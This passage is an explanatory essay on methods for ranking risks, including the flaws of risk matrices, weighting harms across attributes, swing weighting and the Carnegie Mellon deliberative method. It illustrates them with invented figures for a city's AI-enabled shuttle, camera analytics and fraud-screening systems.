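| Loss if it happens | $500,000 (level 2) | $5 billion (level 4) |
| **Score** | **10** | **8** |
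| Expected loss | $300,000 | $150 million |

The billing errors get the higher score, but the hack has 500 times the expected loss. The ranking also depends on arbitrary labels. If the company numbered the severity levels 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the levels would stay in the same order, but the billing errors would score 50 and the hack would score 2,000.

Tony Cox's 2008 article *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* showed that risk matrices have problems beyond multiplying scores. Risk consultant Julian Talbot (2018) summarises the article as showing that a matrix can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and can give identical ratings to very different risks. In the taxi company's matrix, a 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 5% chance of losing $10 billion would both score 8, although the expected losses are $1 million and $500 million.

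Cox also proved that a matrix can do worse than a random ranking when more likely events tend to do less damage. The blog Eight to Late (2009) explains the proof. To illustrate it with invented numbers, suppose a company calls a likelihood "high" above 50% and a loss "high" above $50 million. It rates a risk as low if neither is high, medium if one is, and high if both are.

| Risk | Likelihood | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
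|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hail damage | 65% | $10 million | $6.5 million | Medium |
| Faulty software update | 40% | $35 million | **$14 million** | **Low** |
| Depot fire | 5% | $70 million | $3.5 million | Medium |

The software update has by far the largest expected loss, but the matrix rates it below both of the other risks. Both comparisons are wrong, whereas tossing a coin for each would get one right on average. The pattern is realistic, since scraped doors are much more common than fatal crashes.

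The Delphi researchers avoided some of these problems by asking for the probability of each level instead of a single likelihood score. But their average severity scores still treat the five levels as evenly spaced. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm averages 3, as does one with a 50% chance of negligible harm and a 50% chance of catastrophe. In financial terms, the first would cost at most $100 million, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion.

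For this reason, the chance of catastrophe is often more useful than the average severity. Dangerous capabilities and competition between developers have the same average severity, 3.49, but their chances of catastrophe are 21.5% and 16.6%, respectively. The intervals for these chances overlap, so the difference is uncertain.

### Scoring a risk by its worst harm

The Delphi scale covers ten areas of harm, but experts gave each risk only one set of probabilities across the five severity levels. When several types of harm were possible, they had to use the highest severity level among them, according to MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study. Three hypothetical events show what this rule leaves out.

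| | Factory accident | Hospital network failure | Regional blackout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 120 (severe) | 120 (severe) | 90 (substantial) |
| Financial loss | $5,000 (negligible) | $8 billion (severe) | $90 million (substantial) |
| People whose records leak | 0 (negligible) | 5 million (severe) | 900,000 (substantial) |
| **Overall level** | **Severe** | **Severe** | **Substantial** |

The hospital failure causes all the harm the factory accident does, and also costs $8 billion and exposes 5 million people's records, but it gets the same level. Preventing the leak would not change the failure's overall level, so a manager who looks only at that level would see no reason to pay for prevention. The blackout gets a lower level than the factory accident because it kills 30 fewer people, regardless of its other harms.

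The rule also makes faults in the exchange rates more serious, because an area that reaches the catastrophic level too easily can make the whole risk catastrophic by itself. On the Delphi scale, money is a likely candidate, because the catastrophic level's financial minimum is so low compared with its number of deaths.

Unlike adding the areas together, using the worst harm prevents double counting. If a leak appears under both privacy and civil rights, the overall level is no higher than if it appeared once. An assessor can keep this advantage and lose less information by also reporting the level for every area. Readers would then see that the hospital failure is severe in three areas and the factory accident in one.

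### Are common scales worth using?

The best argument for common scales is that people have to make trade-offs anyway, and they make them inconsistently when they avoid stating a rate. Suppose a city rejects a $30 million sensor upgrade that would prevent two deaths, then approves a $40 million barrier that would prevent one. It has refused to pay $15 million per death prevented, then agreed to pay $40 million. The upgrade would have prevented one more death and cost $10 million less. The city might have noticed if it had calculated the cost per death prevented for both.

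Levels are easier to defend when data are scarce. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) criticises matrices but lists the reasons people like them, including their simplicity and traffic-light colours. Talbot finds that matrices can produce quick results in a workshop. Nobody can precisely estimate the probability of a global democratic collapse, but a table of levels at least gives 272 experts the same words to work with. Levels are therefore reasonable for deciding which risks to study first, provided that nobody multiplies them or uses them to choose between two risks with similar ratings.

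One objection to pricing lives by what people will pay to reduce risk is that the amount depends on their wealth. If residents of a rich district would each pay $200 for a small reduction in risk and residents of a poor district would pay $50 for the same reduction, a city using local figures would value a life in the rich district four times as highly. A single national figure avoids this, but it relies on officials' decision to treat everyone equally, which the payments themselves do not justify.

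Another objection is that adding up harm ignores how it is spread across people. Khlaaf and Myers West describe Starr's distinction between two ways of valuing harm. Under one, each further day of disability a person suffers counts for more than the last, so disabling one person for a year is worse than disabling 365 people for a day each. A total in dollars or years of healthy life normally treats the two as equal.

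Harms to rights are the hardest to convert. The Delphi scale's "minor" level puts systemic discrimination, and severe restrictions on the rights of thousands of people, at the same level as financial losses of $10,000 to $1 million. If 2,000 people lose important rights, the top of that range comes to $500 each. Many people would find that figure insulting, and those who believe that nobody may buy the power to take away another person's rights would reject a larger one too. As with privacy, an assessor can set minimum conditions first and convert only the harms that remain.

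For deaths and money, the assessor can calculate the rate at which the decision would change. Suppose one taxi service costs a city $60 million a year more than another but kills three fewer people a year. The break-even rate is $20 million a death. The city should choose the cheaper service at the US Department of Transportation's $14.2 million, and the safer one at OpenAI's implied $100 million. At California's implied $20 million, the two services tie. If the safer service cost only $6 million a year more, the break-even rate would be $2 million. All three rates are higher than that, so the council could choose the safer service without agreeing on what a life is worth.

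## Ranking risks when the harms differ in kind

A council that compares two taxi services on cost and deaths needs only one exchange rate, between money and deaths. It needs several if the services also differ in privacy or in their effects on a neighbourhood, and people may disagree about all of them.

Suppose a city runs three AI-enabled systems: a driverless shuttle, camera analytics (software that searches street footage for suspicious behaviour) and benefit-fraud screening (software that picks out claimants for investigation). The city can afford to audit only one this year. The table gives invented estimates of the harm each system does in a year.

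| Attribute and metric | Driverless shuttle | Camera analytics | Benefit-fraud screening | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: serious injuries | 8 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Privacy: people whose private information reaches the wrong person | 20,000 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Community: residents of the worst-affected district who avoid a public place or service | 20% | 35% | 40% | 50% |
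| Money: residents' losses | $3 million | $1 million | $6 million | $10 million |

### Dominance

The comparison is easy if one system is worse on every attribute. Suppose the shuttle's previous version caused 9 injuries, exposed 25,000 people's information, kept 22% of residents away and cost them $4 million. All four figures are higher than the current version's, so the previous version did more harm, whatever weight each attribute is given. Decision analysts say the current version dominates the previous one, meaning it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one.

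Assessors should look for dominance first, since it avoids arguments about weights. But it holds only for the attributes on the list. If the old shuttle had a wheelchair ramp and the new one doesn't, the city has to compare them again. Uncertainty can also undermine a finding of dominance. If the old shuttle's true injury rate could be between 6 and 12 a year and the new one's between 5 and 11, the new shuttle may not be safer.

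None of the city's three systems dominates another, because the shuttle is worst for safety, camera analytics for privacy, and fraud screening for the community and money. Dominance becomes less likely as more attributes are compared. If scores on different attributes are unrelated and there are no ties, the chance that one of two systems is worse on all *n* attributes is 1 in 2ⁿ⁻¹, which is 1 in 8 for four attributes and 1 in 16,384 for 15. The true chance is usually higher because real harms often rise together. A system with more users, for example, tends to injure more people and expose more records.

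### Adding weighted scores

When neither system dominates, the usual method is an additive model. The assessor converts each estimate to a score from 0 (no harm) to 1 (the worst plausible result), multiplies each score by a weight, and adds the results:

Total harm = (safety weight × safety score) + (privacy weight × privacy score) + …

The weights add up to 1. Here the city asks two panels for weights, one of hospital doctors and one of tenants from the district with the most cameras.

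| | Shuttle | Cameras | Fraud screening | Doctors' weight | Tenants' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Privacy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Community | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Money | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| **Total, doctors' weights** | **0.545** | 0.35 | 0.36 | | |
| **Total, tenants' weights** | 0.405 | **0.55** | 0.54 | | |

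For the shuttle, the doctors' total is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.545. With their weights, the shuttle ranks first, fraud screening second and the cameras last. The tenants' weights reverse that order, although both panels accept every estimate in the first table.

The panels can agree on which system ranks first without agreeing on exact weights. If the doctors lower the weight on safety and raise their other weights in proportion, the shuttle still ranks first until the safety weight falls to about 0.32. The panels could therefore debate whether safety deserves more or less than about a third of the total weight, which is easier than choosing between 0.45 and 0.5.

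The gap between the cameras and fraud screening is too small to show reliably which is the greater risk. Under the doctors' weights, the cameras would rank above fraud screening if they exposed 97,000 people's information instead of 90,000, and few privacy estimates are that precise.

### Swing weighting

Asking people whether safety matters more than money will not produce usable weights, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake. Most people would rather prevent a death than save $100, but they might rather save $10 million than prevent a sprained ankle. A 2009 letter on ranking methods, reprinted in the National Research Council and Institute of Medicine's *A Risk-Characterization Framework for Decision-Making at the Food and Drug Administration* (2011), describes a formal approach in which people consider each attribute's range of values before stating their trade-offs.

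Swing weighting does this explicitly. Each panel imagines a system that does no harm and picks the attribute it would least like to see swing from zero to the worst plausible result. The doctors pick the swing from zero to ten serious injuries and give it 100 points. They give 40 points to exposing 100,000 people's information, 30 to half a district avoiding a public place, and 30 to a loss of $10 million. Dividing each number by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15.

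Like severity scales, these weights contain exchange rates between harms, but here the panel can calculate the rates and object to them. For the doctors, one injury adds 0.05 to the total and $1 million adds 0.015, so they treat an injury as equivalent to about $3.3 million. The tenants' weights imply about $1.3 million. If either panel finds its rate absurd, it should change its points before anyone ranks the systems.

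A weight becomes wrong if someone changes the range without adjusting the weight. Suppose a colleague extends the safety range from 10 injuries to 25 to allow for a larger shuttle fleet. The shuttle's safety score falls from 0.8 to 0.32, and the other two systems' scores fall from 0.1 to 0.04. With the doctors' old weights, the totals become 0.305 for the shuttle, 0.32 for the cameras and 0.33 for fraud screening. The shuttle drops from first place to last, although it still injures eight people a year.

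The doctors can fix this by reconsidering the larger swing. If 25 injuries are two and a half times as bad as ten, safety should get 250 points out of a new total of 350, or a weight of about 0.71. The shuttle then returns to first place with a total of 0.31, compared with 0.21 for fraud screening and 0.20 for the cameras.

### When harms make each other worse

The additive model works only if the harm from one attribute does not depend on the level of another. Privacy and financial harms can break this condition. Suppose an AI system reveals a woman's address to her violent former partner. She can move if she has savings, but if the same system has also emptied her bank account, the leak is much more dangerous.

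Two imaginary gambles can test whether the additive model fits a person's preferences. In the first, a coin toss decides whether the worst leak and the worst financial loss both happen or neither does. In the second, the coin toss decides which one of the two happens. Each harm has a 50% chance in either gamble, so the additive model gives both gambles the same expected total. Anyone who thinks the first gamble is worse because both harms could happen together needs a different model.

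An analyst can add a term for the combination:

Harm = 0.3 × privacy score + 0.3 × money score + 0.4 × privacy score × money score

With these invented weights, the worst leak and the worst loss each score 0.3 alone, but together they score 1.0 rather than their sum of 0.6. The first gamble has an expected harm of 0.5 and the second 0.3. If the analyst treats all results as certain, a weaker condition is enough for an additive model of three or more attributes. For every pair of attributes, the amount of one harm that people would accept to avoid some of the other must not depend on the remaining attributes.

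The city's scores also leave out its attitude to risk. They rise in a straight line with the number of injuries, so one certain injury counts the same as a 10% chance of ten. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples*, points out that people's attitude to risk may differ from one attribute to another. A city might gamble with its budget but not with its residents' lives. The article's simple solution is to measure everything in one unit, such as dollars, and apply a single utility function *U*, a curve showing how good or bad each outcome is for the decision-maker. The ratio −*U*″(*x*)/*U*′(*x*), which reflects how sharply the curve bends at a loss of *x*, then describes the decision-maker's attitude to risk.

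This makes the calculation manageable, but a city that is cautious about lives and relaxed about money loses that distinction when it converts both to dollars. It could instead use a separate curve for each attribute. The safety curve, for example, could give ten injuries more than ten times the score of one injury.

### The Carnegie Mellon method

People often don't know how much weight they would give each attribute until they compare real cases. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method that lets people both set weights and compare cases. Earlier rankings had mostly avoided weighing attributes against each other. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), for example, reported its 1987 ratings separately for each of the four attributes.

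In the Carnegie Mellon method, experts choose the risks and attributes, then describe each risk in a standard summary sheet. In a later version for homeland security, each sheet was four pages long. The first page had a short description and a table of estimates for every attribute, and the rest explained how the harm happens, who is exposed and current efforts to address it. The shared layout lets participants compare a hurricane and an oil spill line by line.

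Laypeople then rank the risks in two ways, according to EPA's *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*. In a holistic ranking, participants read the sheets and order the risks by overall judgement. In a multi-attribute ranking, they say how important each attribute is to them, and the researchers calculate an order from their answers. Participants work both alone and in groups, so they can learn from each other and still record their own views.

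The homeland security sessions followed this order:

1. Each person reads the sheets and ranks the risks.
2. Each person ranks the attributes, and the researchers calculate a second ranking of the risks from the answers.
3. Each person looks for differences between the two rankings and revises the first one.
4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a ranking.
5. Each person makes a final ranking, which can depart from the group's.

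The third step is the most useful for someone assessing AI. Suppose a tenant ranks the cameras first, but the ranking calculated from their weights puts the shuttle first. The tenant may have forgotten how many people the shuttle injures, and may now move it up. Or they may object to police being able to follow anyone across the city, even if no information reaches the wrong person. In that case the formula is missing an attribute, and the tenant's original ranking was better than the calculated one.

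The National Research Council and Institute of Medicine letter recommends using both approaches for a similar reason. A person ranking holistically can allow for overlap between attributes, whereas a formula double-counts the overlap unless its weights correct for it. The formula is more convenient later, because an analyst can add a new risk without reconvening the participants.

### Do people agree on the results?

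*A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)* (Morgan, DeKay and colleagues, 2001) tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to students at a fictional middle school. Their holistic and multi-attribute rankings were reasonably consistent with each other, both for individuals and for groups. Participants ranked the risks in a similar order even when they disagreed about how important the attributes were.

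This is possible because weights don't always affect the order. If one risk dominates another, the doctors and the tenants will rank the pair the same way. The same is often true when one risk is much worse on most attributes and only slightly better on the rest. For a set of "high-variance" risks, Morgan and colleagues found less agreement between people and less consistency between the two kinds of ranking. A plausible explanation is that weights matter more when a risk is very bad on some attributes and mild on others, as all three of the city's systems are. So people may not agree about AI-enabled systems, even though they agreed about most risks to schoolchildren.

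*Ecological Risk Ranking* (Willis, DeKay and colleagues, 2004) added environmental harm. In three sessions, 23 laypeople ranked ten hazards in a fictional Midwestern county, using sheets that covered 20 attributes. They generally considered health and safety more important than the environment, but the two sets of attributes overlapped in importance, so some environmental information probably affected their rankings. Agreement rose during the exercise. Willis and colleagues suggest that the materials and discussion may have helped people correct mistakes and clarify their values.

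Agreement has risen in other tests too. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of participants' rankings, where 1 means two people chose the same order and 0 means their orders were unrelated.

| What people ranked | First rankings | Final rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Risks at the fictional school | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hazards in the fictional county | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| Environmental risks, in China | 0.29 | 0.70 |
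| US homeland security hazards, group 1 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| US homeland security hazards, group 2 | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| US homeland security hazards, group 3 | 0.15 | 0.54 |

The rise in the second homeland security group is small enough to be due to chance. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks*, which covers the Chinese test, found no cultural differences, such as deference to technical experts, that substantially affected the method's validity.

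More agreement could mean that people learned about the risks or that they gave in to the group. In the homeland security sessions, final rankings followed the group's ranking more closely than people's own first rankings, which fits either explanation. But participants gave the discussions an average score of 5.2 out of 6 for encouraging different opinions. Their rankings also stayed as close to the estimates of harm in the sheets as before, or moved closer, which is better evidence that they used the information.

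None of these tests shows that a ranking is correct. Both procedures use the same sheets, so if a sheet underestimates deaths by a factor of ten, the two rankings can agree and still be wrong.

### Ranking homeland security risks

In 2012, researchers paid 26 members of the public $100 each to spend five to six hours ranking ten hazards to the United States. Participants worked from sheets that described the hazards by 17 attributes, including average deaths a year, the most deaths in a single event, psychological damage, disruption to government and how well scientists understood the hazard. The two death figures let participants distinguish a hazard that kills a few people every year from one that might kill thousands at once.

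On average, participants ranked pandemic flu highest, followed by hurricanes and earthquakes, and ranked anthrax attacks and cyber-attacks lowest. They reported considering a median of 15 attributes but cared most about deaths and severe injuries. The low ranking of cyber-attacks is only as reliable as the estimates available in 2012, and it might change if the sheet accounted for current AI hacking tools.

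People disagreed most about a terrorist nuclear explosion, which one group ranked first and another sixth. Much of the argument was about how likely it was. Some participants pointed out that no terrorist had ever used a nuclear weapon, while others thought that advances in weaponry would eventually make an attack inevitable. Better weights could not resolve this dispute, because it was about a probability that nobody could estimate well.

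The participants came from two cities, and most had answered online advertisements, so their ranking may not represent the country's. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations (2019)* compared the method with a nationally representative survey and found that the method produced more informed rankings with less evidence of bias. This supports using sheets and discussion, although a survey can reach far more people. A study could use both, with a small group explaining its reasons and a survey measuring how many people share them.

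The Department of Homeland Security also used the method itself for threats that cross the border, such as terrorism, smuggling and disease. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* explains that the department didn't have time for a full multi-attribute analysis, but a simple ranking would not show how far apart the risks were. The department therefore added a step that converted the ranking into a ratio scale, on which a score of 80 means twice as much risk as a score of 40.

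The extra step matters when a department has to decide how many risks to study in detail. Suppose four risks score 100, 90, 12 and 10. The department can focus on the first two. If the scores were 100, 97, 95 and 92, the order would be the same, but the department would have little reason to study the first risk and ignore the fourth. The scores are still based on judgements, so they show how much worse people think one risk is than another, not how many more people it will harm.

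Governments outside the US have also used the method. *Prioritizing Environmental Health Risks in the UAE* (Willis, MacDonald Gibson and colleagues, 2010) describes the method's first national use, to help the Environment Agency in Abu Dhabi plan its strategy.

### From ranking risks to comparing decisions

The 2009 letter proposed using the Carnegie Mellon approach to rank broad categories of FDA-regulated products, from cosmetics to vaccines. Its preliminary table had 27 entries, which the National Academies committee wanted to cut to fewer than 20 and ideally fewer than 15. By 2011, the committee had reduced the table to six attributes and changed its purpose from ranking products by risk to comparing the results of decisions that the FDA could make about them.

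Besides exposure, deaths, illness and personal control, the table covers how well institutions could detect and reduce a harm. Detection depends on how common the harm already is. A single case of botulism from canned food is likely to attract attention, whereas a vaccine's side effect may go unnoticed if many unvaccinated people get the same condition. The city would quickly hear about a shuttle that hit someone, but it might take years to notice that fraud screening had slightly raised the number of refused claims. The committee also asks for low, middle and high estimates of deaths, illnesses and the exposed population, to show how uncertain each figure is.

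The committee changed the purpose because the largest risk may not be the best one to work on. A ranking of risks is a good guide to spending only if money reduces all of them equally well. Otherwise, the assessor should rank the changes in risk that each option would produce. The table does this for three hypothetical remedies that cost the same.

| Remedy | Effect in a year | Harm removed, doctors' weights | Harm removed, tenants' weights |
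|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the shuttle near crossings | Injuries fall from 8 to 7 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Blur faces in the footage | People exposed fall from 90,000 to 60,000 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Have a caseworker check each fraud alert before payments stop | Residents avoiding services fall from 40% to 25%, and losses from $6 million to $2 million | **0.105** | **0.165** |

Both panels should choose the caseworkers, even though they disagreed about which system was most harmful and neither picked fraud screening. A dispute about weights may therefore matter much less once the city knows which actions it can take.

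### Has anyone used the method on AI?

No published study appears to have used the Carnegie Mellon method on AI risks. The nearest large exercise is the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues. Experts in that survey were not asked to weight separate attributes, so the results don't show whether two experts who disagreed had different forecasts or different values.

Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an exercise in which members of the public compared AI priorities. The Collective Intelligence Project ran it, with OpenAI as the intended audience. Participants chose between two endings to a sentence about making AI safe for the public, and could add concerns of their own. This method is quick and open to new ideas, but participants compare short statements rather than estimates of how many people each problem would injure or cost money.

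The Carnegie Mellon method would suit a city's choice between a few existing systems, because engineers and auditors could fill in most of the sheets. It would be harder to use for risks such as an AI system escaping human control, because experts would give very different estimates for the sheets and participants might argue about likelihood, as they did over nuclear terrorism. The assessor could give the group separate sheets based on a low and a high estimate, then see whether the ranking changes.

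Any such ranking should come with an explanation. In EPA's *2000 Progress Report* (2000), the Carnegie Mellon researchers argue that decision-makers need a "thick description" of where participants agreed, where they disagreed and which risks are likely to cause trouble. For the city, averaging the two panels' weights would put the shuttle first, with 0.475 against 0.45 for each of the others, but would hide that the tenants consider the shuttle the least harmful of the three.

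### Harms that people refuse to trade

Assigning weights to harms implies that enough of one harm can outweigh another, which some people reject. Suppose fraud screening saves 100,000 taxpayers $120 each by wrongly taking $6,000 from each of 1,000 claimants. The taxpayers gain $12 million and the claimants lose $6 million, for a net gain of $6 million. Many people would still say that the city has no right to take the claimants' money, and that saving taxpayers twice as much would not change that.

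One way to respect such views is strict priority, which means comparing safety first and using the other attributes only to break ties. It works badly with real estimates, because exact ties almost never happen. A system with 7.99 expected injuries a year would rank above one with 8.00, even if it exposed the private information of everyone in the city. Strict priority would also commit the city to spending its whole budget on tiny reductions in the risk of injury, which few people who say that safety is priceless want.

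A more defensible view is that some acts are wrong whatever they achieve. A city might refuse to let police use the cameras to follow a mayor's critics, even if following them would prevent a larger number of leaks elsewhere. A low weight on privacy shouldn't be able to cancel this rule. The city can make it a condition that the system must meet before anyone scores it, as with consent to the use of personal data.

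Other people have no objection in principle to the trade but cannot find a rate. A councillor may be unable to say whether the shuttle or the cameras do more harm. If the councillor thought the two harms exactly equal, cutting residents' losses from the shuttle by $1,000 should make it less harmful than the cameras, but the councillor would probably still be undecided. Some philosophers take cases like this as evidence that two harms can be unequal without either being worse.

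The councillor may instead have a rate but know it only roughly. The assessor can allow for both explanations by using a range of weights. If the councillor would accept any safety weight from 0.25 to 0.45, with the other weights in the doctors' proportions, the shuttle ranks worst for only part of the range, so the councillor's values do not determine which system is worst. If the range were 0.4 to 0.6, the shuttle would rank worst throughout, and the councillor would not need to be more precise.

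### Fixed limits and tables without totals

A city can avoid some trade-offs by setting a limit for each attribute. Suppose it allows no system to cause more than 5 serious injuries a year, expose more than 60,000 people's information, keep more than 45% of a district away from a public place, or cost residents more than $7 million. Fraud screening passes, but the shuttle fails on safety and the cameras fail on privacy, however much money they save.

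Limits protect people from an extreme harm that a good average would hide, but they do not prevent harm that falls just below them. A fourth system with 4.9 expected injuries, 59,000 people exposed, 44% of residents staying away and $6.9 million of losses would meet every limit. Its total would be 0.60 on the doctors' weights and 0.69 on the tenants', worse than all three existing systems on either set. The city also needs to decide what its limits apply to, because if they apply to each system, a company could meet the injury limit by splitting one shuttle service that injures eight people into two that injure four each.

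The city could instead publish the table of harms without a total. The National Academies committee favours describing each effect separately over combining them with weights that readers can't see. One of its examples is infliximab, a drug that relieves rheumatoid arthritis but can make patients vulnerable to fatal infections. Whether the relief justifies the danger depends on personal and social values, and using a single score would impose one set of values without consulting anyone.

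But councillors still have to weigh the rows to choose a system to audit, even if the table leaves out the total. Each will do this privately, and may do it differently next month. The committee accepts that consistency is difficult with only a list of attributes. A table with 15 rows is also hard to take in, and a councillor might simply use the row with the most alarming number.

For the audit, the city could publish the table with each panel's total and state that the shuttle loses first place when the safety weight falls below about a third. A councillor who votes to audit the cameras would then have to defend giving safety less weight than that, dispute one of the estimates, or name a harm the table leaves out.
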